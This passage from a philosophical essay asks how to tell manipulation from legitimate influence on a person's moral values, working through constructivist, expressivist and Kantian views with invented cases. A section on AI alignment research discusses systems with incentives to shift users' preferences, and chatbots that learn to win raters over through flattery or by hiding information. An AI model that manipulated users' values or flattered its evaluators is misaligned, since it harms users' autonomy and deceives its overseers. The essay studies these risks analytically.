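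Levy considers several repairs. The most natural is to say that your judgement about lunch gives you some reason to take any sufficient means of carrying it out, and so some reason to choose each dish. But killing yourself is a sufficient means of ending your hunger, and most people judge that they have no reason at all to do that. One could add an exception for means that the person judges she has no reason to take. Levy replies that the same exception should then apply to necessary means. The traveller who mistakenly saw no reason to board a plane would lose her reason to go to Rome, the result Street set out to avoid. He concludes that constructivists can neither solve the problem nor explain it away.

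This test has trouble when the target's standpoint doesn't settle what to do, because no influence can then lead her away from what it favors. Suppose Janice's reasons for going to Brazil and for staying at home are equally deep, or contradict each other as in Levy's example. Whatever Mike gets her to decide, he has not led her away from a decision that her values favor. Yet people who are torn are especially easy to manipulate, and campaigners spend much of their money on undecided voters.

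Still, few people are undecided about everything. Janice may be undecided about the trip but quite clear that she wants to decide on accurate information and without being frightened into a choice. If so, Mike's exaggerations move her away from how she wants to decide, whatever she chooses. Her values may also set a range for how guilty she should feel, but not an exact level. If they imply only that guilt between 2 and 5 would be reasonable, Mike can raise her guilt from 2 to 5 without leading her astray, but not to 8.

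This doesn't help if her values don't bear on either the decision or how she makes it. Someone who has never thought about what she owes her parents, and whose other values imply nothing about it, has no standard that Mike's influence could violate. She may have one by the end of the weekend, but it may have come from Mike.

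## When the influence changes the standpoint that judges it

Influence can replace a person's existing values as well as give her values where she had none. When it replaces them and we judge the influence by her own standpoint, the answer depends on the time from which we take her values. The procedure in the last section used the values she held before the influence began, but we could use her values from another time.

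Suppose that in January Tonya thinks her monthly donations are enough. Her values support guilt about famine at level 2 on an invented scale from 0 to 10. By December, Irving has convinced her that nobody should take holidays while others starve. Her values now support guilt at level 7, and she feels that guilty. Irving could have changed her mind through a year of argument, in which he introduces her to people who have lived through a famine, tells her openly what he believes and answers her objections. Or he could have done it through a year of pressure, in which he turns her against friends who disagree with him, keeps her up late night after night, and is warm when she gives and cold when she doesn't. Most people would say that he manipulates her only in the year of pressure.

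Irving led Tonya astray in both years by her January values, and in neither by her December values. If his influence has to be acceptable by both sets of values, he led her astray in both years, because it is unacceptable by the January ones. We could instead use the values she would have had in December if she had never met him. If those would still support guilt at 2, he led her astray in both years, and if she would have reached 7 anyway, he did so in neither. None of the four options separates argument from pressure, because Tonya starts and finishes with the same values either way.

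### Judging by the earlier values

The earlier values have the advantage that the influencer has had no chance to tamper with them. But if we judge by them, anyone who changes another person's basic moral values counts as leading her astray, as with Caligula. In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) imagines Alex, a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets joining. Alex learned no new facts about the people he hated, and when he was a member he had no other values strong enough to count against his racism. A friend who talked him out of his racism would count as leading him astray by the values he had then.

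Greif objects that, on Street's view, Alex had no conclusive reason to stay out of the Klan and his regret is a mistake. Greif developed this objection from an earlier one by the philosopher Jaeger, who noted that people often talk about reasons they had in the past but discovered only in hindsight, sometimes because their values had changed. Their earlier values can't have produced those reasons. Jaeger thinks such reasons are so central to moral development that a theory without them is implausible. Greif considers the reply that Alex's regret only expresses his present values, but regret does seem to be about the past.

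Alex, unlike Caligula, can tell us what he thinks of his friend's influence. An observer who relies on Alex's earlier values has to tell him that his friend manipulated him, even though Alex may regard the friend's arguments as the best thing that ever happened to him.

Earlier values may also rest on ignorance that nobody can remove in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes L. A. Paul's idea that some experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, change a person's core preferences and teach her something she could not have learned without them. The test allows an observer to add facts that the target doesn't know. But if Tonya could learn what famine does to people only by spending months with survivors, nobody could have given her that knowledge in January.

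### Judging by the later values

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The relevant judgment is the one they would make afterwards if they had all the evidence and thought clearly. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who is firmly opposed to adopting a child until the government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child so much that when he learns about the government's methods, he is glad it used them. More evidence would not change his mind, because his love isn't a factual error. Asking which values he would prefer to have doesn't help either, because he now prefers a parent's values.

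Being glad of a choice afterwards does little to show that it was a good one, even when nobody was manipulated. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) adapts an example from Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love that particular child and be glad she went ahead, but this is a bad reason not to wait.

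A person may also be glad whichever way someone influences her. If Irving had spent the year persuading Tonya that charity is pointless, she might have thanked him for that too. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) acknowledges that the criterion is ambiguous when a nudge produces the preferences by which people later judge it. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that the criterion gives no unique answer about transformative experiences, because people might be happy with either choice.

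Later values can also depend on earlier mistakes. Greif points out that if someone wrongly abandons a value, she will have different reasons, based on the values she has left. Suppose Irving falsely tells Tonya that her friends laugh at her. She stops caring about them, and since she had wanted the holiday mainly to see them, she no longer has much reason to go. If she learns the truth in December, she will correct her belief, but she may not start caring about them again.

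Sometimes we can't even tell whether a person's values have changed. Greif describes a smoker who knows that by his own values he should stop, says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. He may be acting against his values or he may have new ones, and Greif finds no way to decide between these in Street's theory. This matters because an influencer could describe every lapse he causes as a change in values. How the person feels later is some evidence. If Tonya gives Irving her savings late one night and regrets it at breakfast, she probably acted against values she still had.

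### Consulting both, and weighing them

Requiring approval both before and after would protect the man whom the government pressed into adopting. But it would also condemn Alex's friend, because disapproval beforehand is enough to fail the test. Pettigrew shows that the requirement can be too permissive as well. His Unhappy Parent values parenthood at 128 and life without children at 120. After adopting, she would value parenthood at 12 and life without children at 8. She would approve of a nudge toward parenthood both before and after, since she prefers it at both times, yet the nudge would take her from a life she values at 120 to one she values at 12.

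Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves at different times and take a weighted average of their values. If Unhappy Parent gives her present self three times the weight of her future self, parenthood is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Life without children stays at 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. Happy Parent values parenthood at 8 and life without children at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than 12, and Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge this person to adopt.

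The calculation allows for growth, but it also favours influencers who change people drastically. With these weights, parenthood scores higher if the later self values it at more than 24. A manipulator who produces fanatical devotion will therefore pass the test more easily than one who produces mild contentment, unless the target also cares about how she comes to make her choices. Pettigrew lets people give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. This assumes no moral facts, since each person applies her own morality, but Alex could have used it while he was in the Klan to give no weight to his later self.

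Sometimes a person hasn't decided how much weight her future selves should get. Pettigrew thinks the government may then nudge her only toward what she would choose if she did decide. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' ends, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He suggests the same objection may apply to any actor with great power over a person's life.

### Values without the influence

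Judging an influence by the values someone would have had without it works well for manufactured approval. The reluctant parent would still have opposed adopting if the government had left him alone. The test also permits some growth, because an uncle can teach a teenager patience a year before he would have learned it anyway. But Alex might have stayed in the Klan for life if his friend had not argued with him, and the test would then judge the friend's arguments by a Klansman's values.

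This standard does worst when a person's values are already getting worse. Suppose a woman is being drawn into a cult and her sister talks her out of it. Without her sister, she would have become a devoted member and regarded leaving as a betrayal. The standard therefore implies that her sister led her astray, because it relies on the values she would otherwise have had, even though the cult would have instilled those values. An observer could also exclude the cult's influence, but would need some way to decide which influences to exclude.

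### A formal version

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied the same choice for AI systems. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action a system takes affects the next state of the world, and a reward function scores each step. They added θ, a person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the reward for a step, R_θ, can differ depending on which θ is used to evaluate it. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach.

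In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. As he is now, he scores being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would score it at +100. If a system maximises the sum of R_θₜ, the score Bob gives at each step t, then converting him loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one. Over three steps the net gain is 100, so the system converts him. If the system instead scores every step using his initial state θ₀, it leaves him alone. But if he starts as a believer, the same system keeps him one, and converts him again if he loses his belief.

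Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in her starting values, and can still reward changing them |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards any influence that makes her easier to satisfy |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Often rewards influence that pays off later |
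| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been without the system | Rules out helping her improve on that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, provided her values develop as they would have anyway | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to justify the choice, and it can still reward influence away from those values |
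| ParetoUD | Every state she could reach, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Often allows only inaction |

A system can have an incentive to change the values by which it is judged. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores every step at −10.

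They argue that some common training methods resemble the riskier objectives. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time resembles optimising real-time reward, because users click according to their current preferences. Training a chatbot by having people compare finished answers is closer to optimising final reward, and may teach the model to win raters over by flattering them or hiding information. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions.

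Shortening the period over which a system maximises its score gives it less time to benefit from changing people, but doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait works immediately, and a system that optimises only for the next step doesn't account for the trust it will lose later.

The most important result for judging manipulation is that the same numbers can fit very different cases. Carroll and colleagues note that if we replace the conspiracy theories in Bob's case with something else, the influence may even seem desirable. Bob's numbers could also fit Alex and the friend who argued with him. This is why the four options could not distinguish between Tonya's two years. Any other way of combining her values at different times would also fail if it ignored how they changed.

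Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and propose limits on how a system may change people. Two of these limits are that a person's long-term commitments and short-term wants should not conflict too much, and that she should endorse the whole course of events from her final standpoint. A thorough manipulator could satisfy both, as the case of the reluctant parent shows. They also want influence to be "bounded against manipulation", but applying this limit requires a separate account of what manipulation is.

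*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which changes in a user's moral preferences an AI should follow, and argues that the answer requires understanding the mechanism behind the changes. For example, if a user's later choices reflect preferences formed after careful thought, the AI should ideally follow those preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from single users to whole populations.

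### Judging how the values changed

Philosophers of autonomy had already turned to how a person's desires are formed. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, rejected the idea that a person's desires are her own if they all fit together, because someone could brainwash her into a coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life. He set three conditions for a desire to be autonomous, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*.

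1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Christman was defining autonomy, but we can adapt his conditions to say that influence on someone's values is suspect if the resulting values don't meet them. The conditions distinguish between Tonya's two years. She saw what Irving was doing in the year of argument and did not resist, but in the year of pressure she was exhausted and cut off from anyone who disagreed with him, which would make it hard for most people to reflect. The conditions also make the government's subliminal messages suspect, because the man would have resisted if he had noticed them. It doesn't matter that he is glad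 now. Christman criticised a similar proposal by Robert Young for relying on what a person thinks once she knows where her desires came from, since fierce conditioning could shape that opinion too.

None of this assumes moral facts. Christman requires only modest rationality, mainly the absence of obvious inconsistencies. He later told Mele that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present. According to Quante's *Autonomous by Default* (2013), Christman has since argued that a person need not identify with a desire so long as she is not alienated from it, a change that Quante criticises. Checking only for alienation would not reveal what happened in the year of pressure, because by December Tonya feels quite at home with her new values.

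Christman's first condition raises the question of timing again. The values by which Tonya would resist Irving in June are partly ones he gave her in the spring. A patient manipulator could take steps so small that she would accept each one at the time. The condition can also be too strict. Suppose a court orders Alex to work alongside black colleagues, and he resents it and fights the change in himself for months before his views shift. He resisted the development of his new values, but few people would say they aren't his own.

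Alex resisted mainly because of where the process was leading, so we could amend the condition to ask whether the person, before the influence began, would have objected to the method if she hadn't known what she would come to believe. In January Tonya might have hated the idea of giving up holidays, but she would probably have accepted people changing her mind by telling her the truth and answering her questions. She would not have accepted methods that made her lose sleep and friends. On this version, her earlier values determine how someone may influence her, but not what she may come to value, so moral growth is possible. The amended condition fails for people who object to argument itself, such as a cult member who regards every outside opinion as a temptation.

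It also requires the target to have had values before the influence began. If Mike brought Janice up to put his wishes first, she had no earlier views on his methods for him to respect. Christman's second condition still applies to her. If Mike punished her for asking questions, he inhibited the reflection that might have led her to resist, and her deference isn't fully her own. If he encouraged her questions and she still defers to him at thirty, she is much like anyone who has thought about their parents' values and kept them.

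## Testing influence by improved moral sensibilities

Most people would say that Alex's values got better when his friend talked him out of the Klan. They are relying on some idea of a better moral outlook, rather than on the values Alex had then or the ones he has now. Expressivists think they can make sense of that idea without moral facts, but they first have to answer an objection to their whole theory. If moral language only expresses and spreads attitudes, the friend who argued with Alex and the recruiter who brought him into the Klan seem to have been doing the same thing.

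### Whether moral argument is a kind of manipulation

The charge goes back to emotivism, the early form of expressivism, which claimed that people make ethical judgements mainly to influence one another. Stevenson's *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) gives the example of someone who tells a man that he oughtn't to steal. The speaker wants him to disapprove of stealing, not just to know that other people disapprove of it. Stevenson compared the difference to that between irrigating a desert and describing it. On his account, a munitions maker who says that war is good uses the word "good" in the same way as an unselfish man who says that peace is good.

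One of Stevenson's examples closely resembles the quarrel between Irving and Tonya. Two people agree about all the consequences of a state dole, but disagree about whether the state should pay one, because one of them is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold. Stevenson thought no rational method could settle this. But the sympathetic one might describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other came to feel a sympathy he had never felt before. Stevenson called this "persuasive, not empirical or rational", and saw no reason to scorn it, because he thought people's personalities could grow only through influence of this kind.

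In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre objected that emotivism leaves no real distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative social relations. If people who argue about morals are only trying to change each other's attitudes, they may as well use whatever works, and Kant's advice to treat others as ends and not merely as means loses its point. MacIntyre thought this described modern life as well as a theory, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* reports his diagnosis of a "culture of emotivism". According to a reader's notes on the book, johnnyphilosophy's *After Virtue, Chapter 3* (2025), one typical figure of this culture is the bureaucratic manager, who treats ends as neutral and cares only about efficiency. For example, a charity manager of this type would ask which photograph raises the most money but never whether donors ought to feel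 guilty.

MacIntyre also asked what kind of approval a moral judgement is supposed to express. In a passage that WJEC's *Emotivism* discusses, he objects that emotivists either don't say or answer "moral approval", which makes the theory circular. Stevenson's answer was that someone who merely likes a thing is disappointed when it fails, but someone who morally approves of it is indignant. He admitted that this was rough, and it is hard to say how indignation differs from anger without mentioning wrongdoing. *The Problems with Emotivism* (2000) points out that MacIntyre also attacked other subjectivist theories, so later expressivists can't dismiss his objections as criticisms of Stevenson alone.

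W. D. Falk had made a related complaint in "Goading and Guiding" (1953). One person can goad another into doing something, for instance by nagging her, or guide her by pointing out reasons she can weigh for herself. Falk thought that people say "you ought" in order to guide, and that emotivists had confused this with goading. On this view, Irving guides Tonya if he describes the famine so that she can take it into account, but goads her if he just keeps her upset until she gives in.

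The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that Stevenson divided verbal ways of changing attitudes into "reason", which works by stating facts that the speaker expects to make a difference, and "persuasion", which relies on means such as tone, metaphor and repetition. But this distinction doesn't separate honest influence from manipulation. By Stevenson's definition, Martin Luther King was using persuasion when he repeated "I have a dream", and few people would call that manipulative. Stating a fact, meanwhile, can be a crude form of pressure. Richard Brandt imagined a man who turns against socialised medicine because his favourite club would expel him for supporting it. Anyone who reminds him of this is giving him a reason in Stevenson's sense, simply because it is likely to change his attitude.

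Brandt complained that most people would call such a reason irrelevant. Stevenson agreed that they would, but replied that calling it irrelevant means it ought not to affect the man's judgement. That is a moral opinion, and Stevenson was only trying to describe what people do when they argue.

The same reply works against MacIntyre. Someone can explain how locks open without denying the difference between a locksmith and a burglar. An emotivist can likewise explain how moral language changes attitudes while strongly preferring some ways of changing them to others, but that preference is a moral attitude and not part of the explanation. Lenman (2012) acknowledges this in *Expressivism and Constructivism*. He imagines proposing that everyone else defer to his superior wisdom, by force if necessary. He sees "extraordinarily good moral reasons" to reject this, but thinks expressivism itself gives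 no grounds for rejecting it. So MacIntyre is right that emotivism does not supply the distinction between argument and manipulation, but emotivists can still draw it.

Allan Gibbard, another expressivist, tried to say where to draw the line. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he treats making a moral statement as demanding that listeners accept it too. Kalderon, in *Attitude, Affect, and Authority*, similarly describes a man called Edgar who, in defending abortion, implicitly demands that others respond to it as he does. A speaker who backs such a demand with nothing but insistence is browbeating his listeners. Roughly, Gibbard thinks a demand is legitimate if the speaker could coherently keep making it after revealing everything it rests on. Irving could tell Tonya that he is describing the famine because he thinks hunger matters more than holidays, and still ask her to agree. He couldn't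 coherently ask that after revealing that his real basis was his commission. Nor could Mike keep telling Janice that she should feel guilty for frightening her parents once he had admitted that he was worried about the cost.

An observer can apply this test without assuming moral facts, and it exposes a good deal of insincere influence. It works less well on the condescending principal, who might tell his student openly that he thinks people like her ought to be afraid. To object to him, an observer must be able to say that his view of her is mistaken.

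### Blackburn's account of moral error

If there are no moral facts, it isn't obvious what a moral view could be mistaken about. *Fallibility without Facts* (Gamester, 2022) discusses Simon Blackburn's answer. Blackburn admires qualities in a person's moral thinking such as "information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination, coherence". He knows that other people's shortcomings in these respects lead them to bad opinions, and thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that his own don't. So when he worries that he may be wrong about something, he is worrying that he would change his mind if he improved in these ways.

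Stevenson had reached a similar view by 1968. A person who says "Many things that meet with my approval may not be right" tells her listeners that she is prepared to reconsider. He thought this encourages them to reply and reassures them that she isn't looking for disciples.

Other people might add consistency or impartiality to Blackburn's list. Every item on such a list is itself a value, and people can reject it. A father who thinks he should put his own children first will not agree that a more impartial person is always a better one. Some people do not even see more information as an improvement, such as patients who do not want to hear their prognosis. Blackburn accepts this. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their boat at sea, standing on some planks while they inspect others. Someone who doubts that imagination improves moral judgement can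 investigate whether it does, but only by relying on other things she values, such as information and coherence.

Gamester makes the idea more precise. A person's outlook includes her moral judgements and also her standards for judging outlooks. Write x >_z y to mean that outlook x is better than outlook y by the standards of outlook z, given the ordinary facts. An outlook is accessible from someone's present one if she could reach it by a series of changes, each an improvement by the standards she has at the time. Writing x > y for "x is accessible from y", the definition is:

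x > y if and only if x >_y y, or there is some z such that x > z and z >_y y.

A person's judgement is stable if she holds it and would still hold it in every outlook accessible from her own. There may be questions on which she would never reach a stable judgement, because however much she improved, some further improvement would change her mind again.

Suppose Tonya thinks her monthly donations are enough. She also thinks people should know what their money does, so she reads about the charity's work. Her reading convinces her that a good judge would know the figures and also imagine the lives behind them. When she imagines those lives, she stops thinking her donations are enough, and no further improvement in her moral sensibilities would bring the old opinion back. Blackburn could say the opinion was mistaken, and neither he nor Tonya would need a moral fact to show it.

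### Turning this into a test

Blackburn was explaining moral doubt, so using his idea to identify manipulation extends it. The resulting test differs from one based on the target's own standpoint mainly because it starts with the values of the person judging the influence. An expressivist who says that Tonya's guilt was unwarranted is expressing her own attitude, so she has to start with her own sensibility and ask how it could improve.

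1. The person judging lists the qualities that she thinks make a moral sensibility better. She describes them without referring to the case in dispute.
2. She works out what someone with more of these qualities would think fitting for a person in the target's position. The answer may be a range.
3. She compares the attitudes that the target has after the influence with those that the target would otherwise have had.
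4. If the influence leaves the target further from what is fitting, it has led her astray.

This version of the test applies to the attitude the target reaches. In another version, we consider whether someone with an improved sensibility would approve of the method used to change the target's mind, without knowing what the target would come to think.

The two versions give different verdicts on the year in which Irving wore Tonya down by depriving her of sleep and friends. Suppose an observer concludes that guilt at level 7 would be fitting for Tonya. Irving's pressure raised her guilt from 2 to 7, so on the first version he didn't lead her astray. On the second version he acted wrongly, because hardly anyone who values information and imagination would approve of exhausting people until they agree. Now suppose that guilt at 2 would be fitting, and that Irving brought Tonya to 7 through a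 year of honest argument. On the first version he led her astray, but on the second he did nothing wrong.

The second version is closer to what people usually mean by manipulation. Irving's honest argument may have been bad, but few people would call it manipulative. This version also deals with Cohen's example of someone who "rubs in" a real transgression.

The second version needs some limits. Someone with an excellent moral sensibility might approve of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist to find a bomb, so the question has to be whether she would approve of the method apart from the good it does in this case. She would also disapprove of threatening people with violence, which is coercion, not manipulation. The second version on its own identifies objectionable influence, so it has to be combined with a trickery or pressure account of what manipulators do.

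The first version is also useful because it gives the expected answers where judging by the target's own values did not. Almost anyone who applies it will conclude that Irving's appeal to pity brought Caligula closer to what he ought to feel, that Alex's friend did the same for Alex, and that Mike did not lead Janice astray by telling her that embezzlement was wrong. It makes no difference how coherent the targets' earlier values were.

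### Everyone's own direction is up

The obvious objection is that each side will call a change toward its own values an improvement. The racist principal may think that a mature student knows her place. By his standards, frightening her improves her outlook, so he could apply every step of the test and conclude that he did not manipulate her. An AI that regarded its own values as better than its users' could do the same.

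Words such as "mature" and "sensitive" make this easy. Stevenson described "persuasive definitions", which give a word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force. In his example, one speaker denies that an unschooled friend is cultured, and another replies that true culture is imagination and originality. "The words are prizes", Stevenson wrote, and each speaker tries to award them to the qualities he prefers. Irving could do the same by insisting that a truly sensitive person would feel dreadful about famine. If the test allowed this, it would assume what he and Tonya disagree about, so the first step requires a description that doesn't mention the case, such as "notices when other people are suffering" rather than "feels guilty about famine".

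The objection also exaggerates how much freedom people have, because even if they choose their standards, they don't choose what follows from them. Irving, whom a year of commissions has made sincere, probably thinks, like most people, that a judge should not decide a case in which she has a financial interest. If he applied this standard to himself and saw where his opinion came from, he might well drop that opinion. An observer can use Irving's own standards to argue this with him, and can do the same with a racist whose views depend on false beliefs about his neighbours.

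Someone who has no false beliefs but rates obedience above understanding will not change his mind. An observer can still sincerely say that he is wrong and that he led his student astray, but her verdict rests on values he rejects. This is uncomfortable, but it does not show that the test secretly assumes moral facts. The practical problem is greater, because Irving and Tonya can each apply the test carefully and get different answers. The test may therefore not give them the shared way of settling the matter that blame and excuse seem to need.

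### Equally good improvements

The same person could also reach different moral views depending on how she improved. Suppose that if Tonya first spent time with people who had survived a famine, she would come to think a guilt level of 7 was fitting, and no later improvement would change her mind. If she instead first thought hard about what makes a life worth living, she would settle just as firmly on a level of 2. Both courses are improvements by her present standards, and neither is better than the other.

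Blackburn raised this problem in *Spreading the Word* (1984), using Hume's remark that a man may prefer Ovid when young and Tacitus at fifty. Neither taste is a defect. Blackburn answered that once we see two attitudes as equally admirable, we should stop regarding either as the correct one, and that seeing this is itself an improvement. *Quasi‐realism and Relativism*, a review of his later work, argues that if an ethic reflects people's attitudes, then different attitudes seem to produce different ethics "each with an equal claim to truth". It adds that this may amount to very little if the rival ethic is only an abstract possibility.

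Blackburn's answer seems sensible for questions like Tonya's, since thoughtful people do differ about how guilty the comfortable should feel. The first version of the test would then allow anything between 2 and 7, and Irving would lead her astray only if he pushed her outside that range. He would also mislead her if he told her that everyone who thinks clearly ends up at 7.

However, the first version of the test cannot detect an influencer who exploits branching. If the order of Tonya's experiences determines where she settles, whoever arranges them can choose the result. Irving could introduce her to the survivors first because he knows what she would conclude if she did her thinking first. Everything she learned would be true, and every step would be an improvement by her own standards. Through a long chain of such improvements, a patient influencer might be able to lead her to an outlook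 that would have appalled her at the start. The second version of the test can detect this, because someone who values information would want to know that another equally good route was open to her, and Irving has kept that from her.

### Egan's argument about fundamental error

Blackburn explains error as something a person would correct if she improved. Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that this accounts for many of our worries about being wrong, but fails for our most fundamental moral views. In Gamester's reconstruction, the argument relies on Blackburn's theory treating a person's own views differently from other people's.

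Suppose Irving thinks that comfortable people ought to feel guilty while others starve, and that nothing he would count as an improvement could change his mind. If being mistaken means he would change his mind after improving, he cannot make sense of the thought that he is mistaken. Now suppose that Tonya's opposite view is just as stable by her standards. Irving can easily think she is mistaken, because he disagrees with her and may consider her standards poor. He therefore has to regard himself as immune to a kind of error she can make. Egan calls this "unpardonably smug", using Blackburn's own phrase against him.

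This matters for judging manipulation because Irving and Tonya would each have decided in advance who was mistaken. He would conclude that anything that made her feel guiltier brought her closer to what was fitting, and she would conclude that it took her further away.

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, replies by treating smugness as a vice in moral conversation. He argues that a quasi-realist can show those who disagree with him as much humility as he expects from them. If Irving wants Tonya to listen and be ready to reconsider, he should do the same. This is good advice, and Tonya can tell whether he follows it. But Egan was asking what Irving can coherently think about his own deepest convictions, and showing humility towards Tonya does not answer that question.

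Blackburn replied in 2009 that his proposal describes what people are thinking when they think they might be wrong, not what makes a judgement wrong. Gamester considers this and several other replies inadequate. He argues instead that when two reasonable outlooks disagree at the most fundamental level, it is indeterminate which is correct. Irving then has no more right to call Tonya's view mistaken than she has to call his, so the asymmetry disappears.

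Gamester's reply suits Irving and Tonya, but it depends heavily on the word "reasonable". If the principal's outlook counts as reasonable, nobody can say that his student's fear is unfitting. If it doesn't, someone has to exclude it by standards he does not share. When both outlooks in a dispute count as reasonable, the first version of the test no longer gives a result, so an observer has to look at the method.

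### Street's challenge

Quasi-realists also want to say that torture would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Lenman explains that Blackburn treats this claim as itself a moral one, which expresses disapproval of anyone whose opposition to torture would lapse if she changed her mind. Sharon Street objects to this in "Mind-Independence Without the Mystery" (2011). Natural selection and upbringing have shaped people's moral attitudes. If moral truths don't depend on those attitudes, Street argues, it would be a remarkable coincidence if natural selection and upbringing had led people to the truths. She thinks realists have no good answer, and that quasi-realists inherit the problem if they imitate realists successfully. If quasi-realists give up the claim that moral truths are independent of attitudes, they avoid the problem but can no longer say everything that realists say.

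A quasi-realist can answer from her own moral views that evolution made people care for their children and cooperate with their neighbours, that these are good things to do, and that evolution therefore did not lead people too far wrong. Street objects that this answer assumes the values in question. By the same reasoning, a Klansman could say that his upbringing was good because it taught him that some races are superior, which he takes to be true.

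Tonya reasons in the same way if she uses standards that Irving gave her to approve of her year of pressure. An observer can guard against this mistake by not relying on standards that came from the influence being examined. That does not answer Street's doubt, which applies to all standards. But because the doubt applies equally to Irving's, Tonya's and the observer's standards, it gives none of them an advantage in a dispute about manipulation.

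### Lenman's combination

Lenman suggests that expressivists and constructivists each have what the other lacks. Street identifies judgements about reasons with neither beliefs nor desires, a position Lenman thinks is unstable. If the judgements are beliefs, she should say what they are about, and if they are not, she might as well become an expressivist. He therefore treats them as a special kind of desire. On his view, to think something is a reason is to favour letting it guide deliberation because it, and the aims it serves, can withstand scrutiny in the light of other reasons.

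Lenman's account of moral reasons replaces "my" with "our". To call something a moral reason is to favour letting it guide us because we might all, so far as we are reasonable, agree to endorse it. Lenman says his moral thinking is answerable to other people in roughly the way science is to observation. His conviction that torture is wrong is a deep unwillingness to live under rules that permit it. Anyone who wants to share a moral community with him has to deal with that unwillingness, which stays "on the table of our codeliberations" until someone persuades him to remove it.

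This gives the second version of the test a clearer basis. Tonya's belief that she has done her share is also open to discussion. Irving may try to persuade her to withdraw it, and she may try to persuade him to withdraw his objection to holidays. If he wears her down until she no longer has the energy to hold her view, he has removed it without addressing it. They now agree, but not in the way Lenman wants people to agree. Lenman's account also explains why manipulation matters to everyone, not only its victims, since a community that settles its rules by manipulation has not found rules its members are really willing to live with.

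If moral reasons are those that reasonable people could all endorse, and agreements obtained by manipulation don't count, then we need to know what manipulation is before we can say which agreements count. We can avoid most of this circularity by describing the excluded methods in ordinary terms, as lying to people, exhausting them and cutting them off from anyone who disagrees. Lenman says that his preference for agreement over such methods is itself a moral attitude, but it doesn't assume any particular answer about how guilty Tonya should feel.

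Lenman's account offers less to people who do not want agreement. He considers himself answerable to others if they are willing to engage with him reasonably, and Egon is not. Lenman and anyone who shares his values can condemn Egon, but Egon need not see this as a reason to stop. The Kantian constructivist Carla Bagnoli suggests that the Humean position may be best expressed in expressivist terms, as Lenman does. But she argues that Humeans cannot fully justify the universal authority claimed for some ethical judgements, and that an account of such authority has to start from rational agency.

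## Testing influence by respect for rational agency

Kantian constructivists hope to derive a moral requirement from what every agent does whenever she acts for a reason. Egon, Caligula and the racist principal would then already be committed to it, whatever else they valued. The rule against contradicting yourself is roughly similar. It binds anyone who makes assertions, and we can explain this by what asserting involves, without adding a separate fact that contradiction is bad.

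The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on constructivism explains why Kant rejected two other sources of moral authority. If obligations came from people's sympathies, they would bind only people who had those sympathies. If they came from independent truths that reason perceives, they would guide only people who wanted to follow such truths. Kant concluded that reason must supply its own standard. Korsgaard has made the best-known modern attempt to show how reason could do this.

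### From wanting something to valuing rational agency

*The Value of Humanity* (Stern, 2011) divides Korsgaard's argument into three phases, and one example can illustrate them all. Tonya wants to take a holiday by the sea. Korsgaard thinks that people, unlike other animals, can step back from a wish and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. If Tonya decides that it does, she is acting on a principle, such as that people who have worked hard may rest. She has to adopt the principle herself, because if something outside her imposed it, her choice would not be free. Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws, is meant to express this requirement. Unlike Kant, Korsgaard concedes that this doesn't yet amount to morality, because a rational egoist also acts on a principle, that she should always promote her own interests.

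Korsgaard next tries to show that Tonya must value her own humanity, which for Kantians means her capacity for rational choice. Stern sets out this argument in five steps.

1. Tonya cannot act unless she takes some impulse to be a reason.
2. She cannot take an impulse to be a reason unless it fits some way in which she identifies herself. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity. Tonya might see herself as a loyal friend of the people she will travel with, or as someone who has earned a rest.
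3. She cannot adopt any such identity without also identifying herself as a human being.
4. She cannot identify herself as a human being, in the relevant sense, without valuing her humanity.
5. So she must value her humanity if she is to act at all.

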